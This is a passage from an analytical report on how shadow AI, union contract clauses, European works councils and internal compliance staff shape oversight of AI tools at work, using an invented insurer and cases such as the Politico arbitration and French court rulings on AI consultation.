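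The figure also applies only to organizations that suffer a breach. For a firm with a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, an extra $670,000 averages $33,500 a year. The true cost would be higher if shadow AI also makes breaches more likely. One in five organizations in IBM's study reported a breach involving shadow AI, but all of them had suffered a breach of some kind, so the share among firms in general must be lower.

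### From chatbots to agents

Canale and Soulis are mainly concerned with unapproved AI agents. A chatbot only answers questions, while an agent on an employee's computer can open files, run commands and install software with the same permissions as the employee. If the reviewer set one up to summarize claims, it could read hundreds of files while she was at lunch. It might also leave behind small programs that keep running after she has forgotten about them.

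Developers were probably the first to use such agents widely. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developers' work environments. Just over half the developers had installed at least one connector that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI agents to tools and data. Some of these connectors were missing from the company's central inventory. The data don't show how many of the connectors were approved.

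The Australian interviewees, by contrast, knew of no unapproved agents as of early 2026. "It's just chat," one said. They may have been right, since few people at a water company write software for a living. But they may have missed some agents, because a homemade one can be a few dozen lines of code that don't appear on any list of installed products.

Canale and Soulis built a detector for AI agents and tried it on one computer with 12 test agents. Simple rules that looked for agent-like behavior also flagged every ordinary program that behaved the same way. Their detector avoided those false alarms by checking which outside service a program was talking to. It detected every agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that worked on and off in only about one scan in three. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of detecting such an agent, the chance of missing it for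 a whole eight-hour day would be about 4%. An agent that ran once for two minutes could easily go undetected.

They also argue that the amount of unapproved software could grow exponentially as agents create tools, some of which create more tools. They base this on a model with assumed growth rates and state that it is not an empirical measurement.

### Bans, approved tools and amnesties

The Melbourne study seems to show that bans on generative AI backfire. Among AI users whose employer had banned it, 67% had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public tools, compared with 33% of those whose employer had no policy. The study concludes that bans may be ineffective.

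But a ban changes who counts as a user, because cautious employees stop using AI. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. At the firm without a policy, 75 employees use AI, and 33% of them, or 25 people, have uploaded something they shouldn't. At the other, a ban has cut the number of users to 30, and 67% of them, or 20 people, have done so. The rate is twice as high at the firm with the ban, but fewer of its employees have leaked data. Firms may also ban AI because of a leak, as Samsung did in 2023 after discovering that employees had put sensitive source code into a public chatbot.

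The one Australian organization that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early. The ban may have worked, or staff may have switched to their phones, which it couldn't monitor. Managers elsewhere feared this, and one said of AI use on personal devices that "we can't see it at all". Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition barely changes the risk, but such a result depends on how many people the modelers assume will evade the ban.

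Approved alternatives probably help more, though they don't completely replace private tools. Many of the Australian organizations provided one, usually Microsoft Copilot, but some staff kept using the tools they already had, out of habit or because those tools did more. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

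Official tools can also bring more supervision. Arntz and colleagues found that employees whose main AI tool came from their employer used AI more often and got more training, but were also more likely to have software assign or evaluate their work. An employee who dislikes being watched may prefer her own account even if the company's tool is just as good.

There is little evidence on amnesties, which let staff report without punishment the tools they have used. Kirlappos and colleagues promised confidentiality in their study, which suggests that people talk more freely when they expect no consequences. But an amnesty doesn't protect anyone from looking lazy. In PagerDuty's survey, 33% of people who used AI in their work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leaders. It would therefore be better to let teams say anonymously which tools they need than to ask individuals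 which ones they have used.

The insurer could test both measures by giving a random half of its teams an approved tool and an amnesty, and giving the other half the same three months later. It should measure hidden use with an anonymous survey as well as network records, because visits to chatbot websites also fall when people switch to their phones. It should also ask reviewers why they use the chatbot. If the reason is that they have only four minutes per file, an approved summarizer will keep medical records inside the company, but reviewers still won't have time to read them.

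## Union contracts as a source of AI rules

Management writes most of a firm's AI rules and can change them when they become inconvenient. If the insurer gives its staff an approved chatbot and an amnesty, for example, it can withdraw both a month later. A collective agreement, by contrast, is a binding contract between an employer and a union. Neither side can change it alone before it expires, and employees have a way to enforce it.

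### From a clause to a remedy

Suppose the insurer's claims reviewers have a union and want more time per file. The department head can ignore a preference, but the union can turn it into a control in four steps:

1. **Clause.** In contract talks, the insurer agrees to give reviewers at least 15 minutes for each AI-drafted refusal.
2. **Grievance.** A few months later, the department head allows only four minutes. The union files a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract, and the two sides try to settle it.
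3. **Arbitration.** If they fail, an arbitrator hears witnesses, reads the contract and decides. US courts rarely overturn such decisions.
4. **Remedy.** The arbitrator may order the insurer to restore the 15 minutes, or leave the two sides to negotiate what happens next.

Putting AI rules in a union contract lets the reviewers enforce them, and they know how long they get for each file even if the board doesn't. A reviewer who complains alone risks annoying her boss, but a union can complain on behalf of the whole department.

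However, a union mostly enforces what its members want enforced. Reviewers with too little time have a reason to complain, but a reviewer who approves drafts without reading them does not. If the insurer tries to discipline her, the union will probably defend her. A contract is therefore better at securing the conditions for careful review than at ensuring that reviewers do it.

### What the clauses require

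AI clauses differ in how much they leave to management:

| Type of clause | What the employer must do | Where one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union before introducing a tool | Las Vegas casinos |
| Duty to bargain | Negotiate before using it | ZeniMax, a video game company |
| Human oversight | Have a person check the output | Politico, a news organization |
| Consent | Ask before digitally copying a person | Film and television studios |
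| Limits on monitoring | Restrict or explain the data it collects on staff | Various industries |
| Job protection | Retrain staff, or keep AI from replacing them | ZeniMax |
| Ban | Do without a technology | East Coast ports |

The casino clause is from Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). The union contract at Microsoft-owned ZeniMax requires AI to support workers rather than replace them, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The company must also notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools.

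Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Technically's *Automation meets arbitration* that clauses now often focus on process: notice, information and a formal role in discussions. Employers probably find these easier to accept, because a duty to bargain in good faith does not oblige them to agree. The union can object before the firm has spent its money, but what it gains by objecting depends on its strength.

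Contract limits on monitoring workers can conflict with AI oversight. A clause against tracking individual productivity might stop an insurer from timing each reviewer's checks or counting the planted errors she catches. The union and the insurer could agree that the insurer may collect these figures for whole teams but not use them for discipline.

### The Politico arbitration

One of the first major US rulings on an AI clause came from a dispute at Politico, whose journalists belong to the PEN Guild, a unit of the NewsGuild. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration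 on AI protections* (2025).

The dispute concerned two tools. The first, "Live Summaries", published AI-written coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and of that fall's vice-presidential debate. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) reports that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide barred. The second, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 and wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. It described *Roe v. Wade* as still law and invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

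The union says it first filed grievances in August 2024. Those must have concerned the summaries, since the report builder launched seven months later. The two sides failed to settle, and an arbitrator heard the case in July 2025.

Management argued that the tools were experiments and that the newsroom's editorial standards did not apply to them. Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that the report builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial workers did not review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). Asked about one faulty report, Schatz said, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article" (MediaPost, *AI Fail Politico Tool Generates Factual Errors*).

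This defense has some logic, since a software company's test product need not follow a newspaper's style guide. But the reports carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists' work, and subscribers had no reason to care which department had built the tool. If the defense had succeeded, any employer could have avoided a human-oversight clause by giving the AI system to a department without human reviewers.

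On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both tools had broken the contract. Politico had not given the union the required notice or a chance to bargain, and no editor had checked the output. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", which he named as accuracy and reliability. These details come from the union's account of the decision, but management did not publicly dispute them. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) printed the full statement in which Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the ruling.

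The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools at center of landmark* (2026).

The clause therefore stopped two tools that the company's own managers had allowed, but the ruling came 15 months after the first grievances. The report builder apparently remained available until the settlement, so subscribers could have been reading its mistakes for about a year. The case was also unusually easy to decide, because nobody had reviewed the output. If Politico had assigned one editor to approve 400 reports a day, the union would have had to argue about what "human oversight" means.

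### Why employers prefer a policy to a clause

The New York Times prohibits its newsroom from using generative AI without human guidance and review. But in April 2026, its managers resisted putting that rule in the union contract, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). They argued they needed flexibility because the technology was changing. ProPublica's staff held a one-day strike that month, partly over AI. Its chief product officer, Tyson Evans, said it was too soon to make commitments in a multiyear contract.

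The employers' concern is reasonable. A contract signed in early 2022 might have lasted until 2026 without mentioning chatbots, and a badly worded rule could have blocked useful tools that whole time. But the two sides can agree to renegotiate one clause early. If managers expect to keep a rule anyway, putting it in a contract mainly makes it enforceable. Their reluctance suggests that they want to be able to drop the rule, though they may also fear disputes over its wording.

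At the newspaper chain McClatchy, a contract clause can determine whether reporters' names appear on versions of their stories that an AI tool has repackaged for particular audiences. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these versions carry the reporter's name and a note that AI assisted. At the Sacramento Bee, which ratified a contract with AI terms in February 2026, reporters withhold their names. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," said Ariane Lange, a reporter and union officer there. A McClatchy executive said the company would use reporters' names wherever a contract didn't forbid it.

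The Sacramento reporters can refuse to vouch for the AI versions, but their paper still publishes them. At the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, reporters worried that refusing would make them fall behind in page views, which their bosses track. Several McClatchy unions have filed grievances alleging that the company introduced the tool without the notice their contracts require.

### Cranes, actors and scripts

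The dockworkers' contract for East and Gulf Coast ports keeps a ban on equipment that works without any human involvement, but allows partly automated equipment under conditions that protect jobs. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association ratified the six-year contract in February 2025, after a three-day strike in October 2024.

A ban of this kind is easy to enforce, because anyone on the dock can see whether a crane has an operator. But the ban applies even if an automated crane would be safer or cheaper. It is unclear how much the ports lose as a result. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. That weakens the case that the ban holds back trade, although a port with equal output and fewer workers may still have lower costs.

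In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers mechanize in return for job guarantees and about $29 million for its members.

In 2026, the Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA tried to make studios pay for using AI performers. Before talks began, people in the industry expected it to propose a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production that used a synthetic performer would pay a union fund what it would have paid a human. The studios refused because such use was still hypothetical for them, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

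Producers agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer is better for the purpose than both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can seek damages that may exceed the actor's lost pay, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

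The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, sees an advantage in this and told TheWrap that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". Suppose a synthetic performer costs $2,000 and an actor $10,000. If a producer sees a 30% chance of losing in arbitration and paying $30,000, the synthetic performer's expected cost rises to $11,000, and hiring the actor is cheaper. But the vague wording also deters producers who have a good reason to use a synthetic performer, and a few lenient rulings could remove most of the deterrent.

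The rules on digital replicas are more precise. For productions that begin filming in July 2027 or later, studios will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. During a strike, they also can't use a replica in ways that require consent if the actor could have refused to work. Without that rule, actors would have less power to stop a production, and the union would find it harder to defend the other rules.

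The writers won fewer new AI provisions. Their 2026 contract keeps the AI protections they won in 2023, including a promise that studios won't force writers to use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The main addition requires a studio to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay them.

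### Whom union leaders answer to

Unions have internal politics too. Their leaders need the votes of current members, who differ in how much AI threatens them and have other demands. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) covers the new AI terms in a few lines. The union describes its health fund as a key focus of the talks and expects the fund to receive at least $321 million more over four years. Writers may have cared more about health insurance, or the studios may have been more willing to concede on it.

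Suppose the insurer's union has 1,000 members, of whom 200 review claims. The insurer offers either to hire ten more reviewers, at a total cost of $800,000 a year, or to give every member an $800 raise. The extra colleagues might be worth $5,000 a year to each reviewer, or $1 million altogether. But the other 800 members would gain nothing from them, so the raise would win by 800 to 200 if everyone voted selfishly. Customers would benefit from better checks but have no vote. The reviewers might still win by promising to support the sales staff's demands next time.

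Future employees can't vote on a union contract. A union can accept a promise of no layoffs that still lets the firm stop replacing people who leave. Current members keep their jobs, but fewer people are left to check the AI's work.

Union members have to accept or reject a contract as a whole, so a vote to approve it is weak evidence of what they think of its AI terms. SAG-AFTRA's members approved theirs with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it.

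Unions also disagree with one another over how to respond to AI. LRI Online, published by a labor-relations consultancy, describes a split on the question within the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions. Unions' interests can differ. For example, electricians may gain work building data centers, while call-center staff may lose work to the AI systems that run there.

How a union bargains may affect what its contract covers. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 US union members in early 2025. Members were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause on monitoring or automated management if their union had invited them to bargaining sessions, and the difference was similar if it had prepared to strike. Both differences remained after adjusting for industry, union and personal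 characteristics, but they don't prove cause and effect. People who attend bargaining sessions may simply know their contract better.

### Do unions protect quality or jobs?

The union's interests matched those of Politico's readers, because the journalists wanted to keep their work and reputations and the AI tools were making serious mistakes. A tool that works well is a harder case. The arbitrator's reasoning was tied to accuracy, so it would carry less weight against a system that made fewer errors than reporters. The NewsGuild goes further in its published demands, which are that AI be used to assist with journalism, "not for original work creation". A union with that aim would still object to the more accurate system.

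The best evidence that unions can improve quality comes from outside AI. In *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (2016), Dube, Kaplan and Thompson compared California hospitals where nurses had voted for a union with hospitals where they had voted against one. Patients at the unionized hospitals did better on 12 of 13 measures that nursing is likely to affect. The largest improvements came in the year of unionization, which makes it more plausible that the union caused them. Nurses may have become freer to report problems, or better pay may have kept experienced staff. Either could help people check AI, but the study did not test that.

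The economic case against unions starts from the hold-up problem. Suppose an insurer can spend $10 million on an AI system that will save it $15 million. Once it has paid, the union threatens to strike and wins half the savings in higher wages. The insurer is left with $7.5 million, less than it spent. If it expects this, it won't buy the system, and both sides lose their share of a $5 million gain. They could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand to split the $5 million. A duty to bargain before deployment can therefore help investment, if the talks happen before the firm buys the system and both sides keep to the deal.

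In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017), Bradley, Kim and Tian compared US firms where a union had narrowly won a workplace election with firms where it had narrowly lost, since chance largely decides such close votes. Three years after the election, a union victory had reduced the number of patents by 8.7% and their quality, measured by citations from later patents, by 12.5%. Spending on research and development also fell.

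*Unions and Innovation* (2003), a review of earlier research by Menezes-Filho and Van Reenen, found that unions had consistently negative effects on research spending in North America but generally not in Europe, where most of the studies were British. The effect may therefore depend on how unions and employers bargain. This is good evidence that unions can reduce innovation in the United States, but an insurer that buys an AI system is adopting a technology, not inventing one, and the review found no consensus on whether unions slow the spread of new technology.

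Nobody has yet compared similar firms with and without AI clauses, measuring both how quickly they adopted useful systems and how many harmful errors reached customers. Such a comparison would settle the matter for AI.

### How many workers have an AI clause

Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told Axios that the union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. An earlier count of NewsGuild contracts, in *It's in Your Contract* by its parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), was 58. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) covers more industries. It contains technology clauses from more than 175 agreements, drawn from a review of over 500, but many of those clauses concern technology in general rather than AI specifically.

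In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 38% of union members said their contract had at least one clause on monitoring or automated management, and 42% didn't know whether it did. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. This uncertainty also makes enforcement harder, because employees who don't know about a clause are unlikely to report that their employer has broken it.

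Most US workers have no union contract to which AI rules could be added. Unions represented 11.2% of US workers in 2025, about 16.5 million people, according to Axios. The share was 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. If 38% of all represented workers had a clause on monitoring or automated management, they would make up only about 4% of the workforce.

New unions can't close this gap quickly. They take an average of 463 days to ratify a first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). A union formed in March 2025, when Politico launched its report builder, would typically have had no contract to enforce until the summer of 2026.

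## Works councils: consultation and consent required by law

European employees can have a say over AI even where no union has negotiated a clause about it. In many countries they can elect a works council. Employers must by law inform or consult the council before acting, and on some matters they need its consent. Courts in Germany and France have ruled on how these rights apply to AI.

### Being told, being asked and having to agree

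Suppose the invented insurer has a European office with a works council, and wants its AI drafting system to go live there on January 1. How much the council can do depends on which right it has:

| Council's right | What the insurer must do | If the council objects |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Explain the system and hand over documents | The insurer can launch anyway |
| Consultation | Also ask for the council's opinion and wait for it | The insurer can launch once the consultation is over |
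| Consent | Reach an agreement | The insurer has to wait for a deal, or for an outside body to decide |

Consultation need not delay a launch. If it takes two months, an insurer that starts consulting in October can still launch on January 1. An insurer that needs the council's consent can't plan as confidently, because it doesn't know when the council will agree.

The council's rights also affect how the review is designed. Suppose the council learns that reviewers will have only four minutes per file. If it has only a right to information, it can complain. If it has a right to consultation, it can present an expert's report before the launch, though managers can still reject it. If the insurer needs its consent, the council can withhold it until reviewers get more time per file, even if the law gives the council no say over staffing. It can also withhold consent to get something unrelated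 to AI.

### Germany and the monitoring rule

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives councils rights at several stages of an AI project. Under section 90, the employer must inform the council while it is still planning to use AI and discuss the effects on employees. Section 80 lets the council bring in an expert at the employer's expense, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). Since a 2021 reform, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the employer can't argue that the council doesn't need one.

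The strongest right is in section 87(1) no. 6, which requires the works council's consent for "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court has long held that a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), so an employer that doesn't intend to monitor anyone may still need consent. In *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*, Keßenich expects the rule to cover almost every AI system that an employer introduces.

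The rule also covers many controls on AI, so it can conflict with oversight, as union limits on monitoring can. The German office would need the council's consent to log how long each reviewer spends on a file, even though the board needs that log to know whether anyone reads the files. The council might accept individual records if only an auditor can open them. It might also refuse them altogether, which would protect careless reviewers as well as overworked ones.

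If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can turn to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. An employer that goes ahead without consent risks an injunction, and Covington warns that a court may decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the AI system.

Councils can't use this right to demand a new system, according to Keßenich. A council that wanted a log to prove that reviewers have too little time could ask for one, but the employer could refuse. The law thus gives councils more power to limit monitoring than to obtain evidence.

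### France: when a pilot counts as deployment

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before they introduce new technology. The council's opinion doesn't bind the employer, but the employer can't start the project until the consultation ends. The consultation normally takes two months if the council appoints an expert.

Employers have tried to avoid the duty by calling a rollout a trial. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes the first prominent case, which a court in Nanterre decided in February 2025. In January 2024, a company told its council about several new AI applications but refused to consult it. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. The council sued again in November because staff were already using the tools.

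The company replied that it was still experimenting. The judge disagreed, because all the employees concerned were using the tools, at least in part, in their real work. He called this a first implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. The company also had to pay the council €5,000 in provisional damages and faced a penalty of €1,000 for each day it disobeyed, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a legal weekly. A two-month consultation in January 2024 would have ended by that spring, but the company was still in court 13 months later.

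French judges have since decided several similar cases, which CMS, a law firm, discusses in *Intelligence artificielle*, *Déploiement de l’IA* and *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*:

| Court and date | What the employer did | Did it have to consult? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, September 2025 | Updated a human-resources chatbot on which it had already consulted | No |
| Paris, September 2025 | Extended a generative AI platform from about 800 employees to everyone | Yes |
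| Nanterre, January 2026 | Replaced one AI tool for recording staff skills with two others, extended them to all staff and used their data in annual reviews | Yes |
| Paris, February 2026 | Let volunteers try Microsoft Copilot for four months | No |

How the employer used the technology mattered more than the technology itself. The new tools in the January 2026 case did little more than the old one, but their data now fed into decisions about people's careers. The Copilot trial was short and voluntary, and the employer had not yet decided whether to keep the tool.

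Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, criticized the ruling on the generative AI platform because the judge had admitted that the platform's effects on staff were not yet known. He argued that a council should have to point to a foreseeable risk before it can demand a consultation, and that 800 people had used the platform long enough to reveal one. But the employer could more easily find out how the platform had affected those people than the council could. If councils had to prove the effects first, an employer could avoid consultation by not looking for them.

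The rulings give employers a reason to keep trials small, short and voluntary. This also helps oversight, since a firm can still reject a tool that nobody depends on yet.

### A publisher and its copy editors

Managers at Infopro Digital, a French publisher of trade magazines, gave staff generative AI tools without consulting the works councils at two subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur. According to the staff representatives' statement, SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, management argued that generative AI was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organization of work.

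In July 2025, a judge in Créteil, near Paris, held that AI's novelty was "not seriously contestable". He suspended the AI tools until the works councils had given their opinions, but let management's working groups on AI continue, as CMS's *L'IA suspendue* explains.

The representatives described what followed in another statement, SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025). Management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and Digi, and not until late August. The consultation began a month later. The councils' experts reported that staff lacked information and training, and that management had no idea how AI would affect employees' jobs. Both councils gave negative opinions. Management promised training but rejected both a charter on AI use and regular further consultations, and it turned the tools back on by early December. The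 councils got two tools suspended for about three months and obtained two critical reports, but management kept its plan.

In May 2026, the company announced that it would cut all 19 of its permanent copy editors' jobs. Five new editors would work with AI across 26 titles, according to SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026). Copy editors check and correct articles, so the company planned to remove most of the people who would have caught an AI system's mistakes. Management called the tests "very conclusive". But a union delegate who attended the first demonstration said that the tool's fact-checking consisted of highlighting facts and that its rewriting made the article longer, according to Bouvines (2026), in *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage*.

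Gisi's council went back to court in July, and in September the Créteil court suspended the plan, including eight dismissals at Gisi. The council argued that management had never tried the tool's new functions under real conditions (Paquette, 2026, *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA*). Management had also conceded that people would have to check the AI's work, so it couldn't deny that someone's workload would grow. The court ordered realistic tests and dummy issues of the magazines to establish which of the copy editors' tasks the tool could do.

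The council was trying to save jobs, but the order it obtained requires the evidence a careful board would want before removing human checkers. The judge did not rule that the tool was bad at copy editing. If the tool does well in the tests, the company may still be able to dismiss the eight employees.

The 2025 penalty of €1,000 a day was roughly 1% of the two subsidiaries' operating earnings, which the representatives put at €38.4 million for 2024, or about €105,000 a day. A manager who expected large savings from AI could have treated the penalty as a business expense. The court set the 2026 penalty at €8,000 a day, for up to three months.

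Some unions still complain that employers deploy AI without talking to them. At RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, the union CFE-CGC filed a formal alert over AI in September 2026, according to *IA à la RATP* (Redon, 2026).

### Private accounts in Hamburg and Paris

A German medical technology manufacturer found a way to let staff use AI without asking its works council for consent. It published guidelines that allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts they had to open at their own expense. The group works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to prohibit the use of these tools and make the company take the guidelines off its intranet, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

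In January 2024, the court refused. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, the court found that the guidelines told employees how to do their work and so didn't need the works council's consent, unlike rules about how employees behave at the workplace. It also found that ChatGPT was not a monitoring device under section 87, because the employer had not installed it and couldn't see the data it collected.

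This reasoning gives employers an awkward incentive to let staff use their own chatbot accounts. Suppose the insurer's German office wants its reviewers to have a chatbot. If it buys one and logs how they use it, it needs the council's consent, which may take months to negotiate. If it lets them use their own accounts, it can start immediately and pays nothing. But it avoids needing consent largely because it can't see what its staff are doing. Keßenich himself advises employers to allow only company accounts, because confidential data can leak from private ones.

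The ruling also gives councils a reason not to demand too much. If a council blocks the official chatbot for a year, employees may switch to private accounts, over which the council has even less influence.

The Hamburg decision is a weak precedent because it came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings and depended on facts that an employer could easily change. A company would have a much weaker case if it paid for the accounts, required employees to use them or collected reports on their use.

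French employers have less to gain from employees' private use of AI. On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on a specialist media company that had an AI editorial assistant on its intranet and an IT policy on tools such as ChatGPT. The court held that the company still had to consult even though some staff had already been using AI on their own initiative. It also held that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere, and suspended the tools until the consultation was complete. These details come from Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), which doesn't name the company. The case was probably part of the Infopro Digital dispute, since the facts match and appeals from Créteil go to Paris. If so, the councils had already given their opinions, and the ruling matters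 mainly for other companies.

The Hamburg court considered consent to monitoring, while the Paris court considered consultation on new technology at a company that had provided its own tool. An employer that provides no tools and issues no guidelines might avoid both duties, but it would also have no AI oversight.

### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. This duty, like the Act's duties on human oversight, will apply to AI used in employment from December 2, 2027. The insurer would have to tell its reviewers and their representatives about a system that scores the reviewers' performance, but probably not about one that only drafts replies to claims.

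The duty adds little in France or Germany, where councils usually have stronger rights already. It matters more where national law is weak or nobody has elected a council, because the employer must also tell the affected workers about the system. But the Act gives these workers only a right to information and doesn't let them delay the system by objecting.

### Delays and agreements

Employers complain that councils take too long. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) describes the monitoring rule as a frequent source of paperwork that can delay digital projects. Luther, another law firm, accuses some councils of obstructing software only to exercise their rights. Both firms advise employers, and neither shows how often these problems occur, but the rule does make obstruction easy because almost any software can monitor someone. A council can demand negotiations over a harmless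 tool and use them to bargain for something else.

The works councils at Infopro Digital blamed the delay on management's refusal to negotiate, and the sequence of events supports them. Germany's upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, called for stronger councils in *Drucksache 239/25* (2025) and maintained that employees' participation rights demonstrably improve business decisions.

Germany's governing coalition announced in July 2026 that it wanted to make introducing AI easier and faster while respecting works councils' rights. According to Covington, it left employers' associations and unions to come up with the proposals. That may produce a workable compromise, but it also lets either side stall.

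Employers and councils can save time without a new law by agreeing on general rules first. IBM in Germany has such a framework agreement with its group works council. Under it, AI may make recommendations about employees, but a person has to make the decisions. The company has to explain what its systems do, and a joint ethics council examines them.

Suppose a company introduces 12 AI tools, one after another, and negotiates over each for three months. The talks take three years in total. If the company instead spends six months negotiating a framework and then two weeks checking each tool against it, the whole process takes about one year.

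### Do councils slow technology down?

As with unions, the economic fear is the hold-up problem. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a change in German law. Stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but a reform exempted smaller ones that incorporated after August 1994. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors. Whether a firm had worker directors therefore depended partly on when it incorporated.

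Firms with worker directors had more capital than firms without them and did not pay noticeably higher wages. If hold-up were a serious problem, they should have invested less. This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the firms did not choose their legal regime with the reform in mind. The result counts against the general fear that giving workers a voice discourages investment. It doesn't show that a veto over software is harmless, because worker directors with a third of the votes can lose every vote, while a German works council can withhold its consent.

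Studies of workplace-level representation mostly report correlations, and their findings conflict. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), Belloc, Burdin and Landini analyzed a survey of more than 20,000 European establishments and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data analytics, even after adjusting for size and industry. Councils may make new technology easier to introduce, for example by securing training. But well-run firms may also be more likely to have both robots and a council.

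Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found in German data from 2016 that workplaces with a council generally had less digital technology (*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, 2019). The exception was workplaces where many people did physically demanding jobs. There, councils seemed to encourage it. That would make sense if councils judge technology by what it does for the people who elect them. A warehouse worker may welcome a machine that lifts boxes, while a claims reviewer has less reason to welcome software that writes her letters and times her.

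There is less evidence on AI specifically. Lane, Williams and Broecke analyzed surveys of workers and employers in seven countries for the OECD in 2023. They found that AI users were more likely to say AI had improved their performance and working conditions if their employers consulted staff or their representatives about new technology. Consultation may have led to better tools, but employers may also find it easier to consult staff about tools they expect staff to like.

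## Compliance, risk and responsible-AI staff

Control staff are the employees in compliance, risk, security, audit or responsible-AI roles whose job is to check or restrain other units. They usually have only the powers that management gives them, unlike a works council, which has a legal right to delay an AI system.

Suppose the insurer's compliance officer thinks four minutes is too little time to review a refused claim. She can advise the head of claims to hire more reviewers, but the head of claims can ignore her. If the launch needs her signature, she can delay it by asking for a test with planted errors. She can also escalate the dispute to the chief operating officer or the board. If she has a veto, she can block the launch unless someone more senior overrules her.

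A veto is hard to use, even though it sounds like the strongest of these powers. An officer who blocks a $10 million system has to defend her decision to the executives who wanted it, and they may replace her if she blocks three. An officer who can only advise may achieve more if managers expect the board to ask what she said. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a veto gives an officer formal authority, but her real authority depends on what she knows and on what happens to people who ignore her.

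### What gives an objection weight

A compliance officer's boss can hold back her promotion or dismiss her. If that boss is the head of claims, whose bonus depends on cost per claim, the officer risks her career each time she asks for a slower check. If she reports to a committee of the board, the head of claims can complain about her but can't fire her. But she may learn less, because claims staff may be less open with somebody who works for the board.

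If part of a reviewer's bonus depends on the savings from AI, a two-month delay costs her money too. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports paying a fixed salary to people who do the checking.

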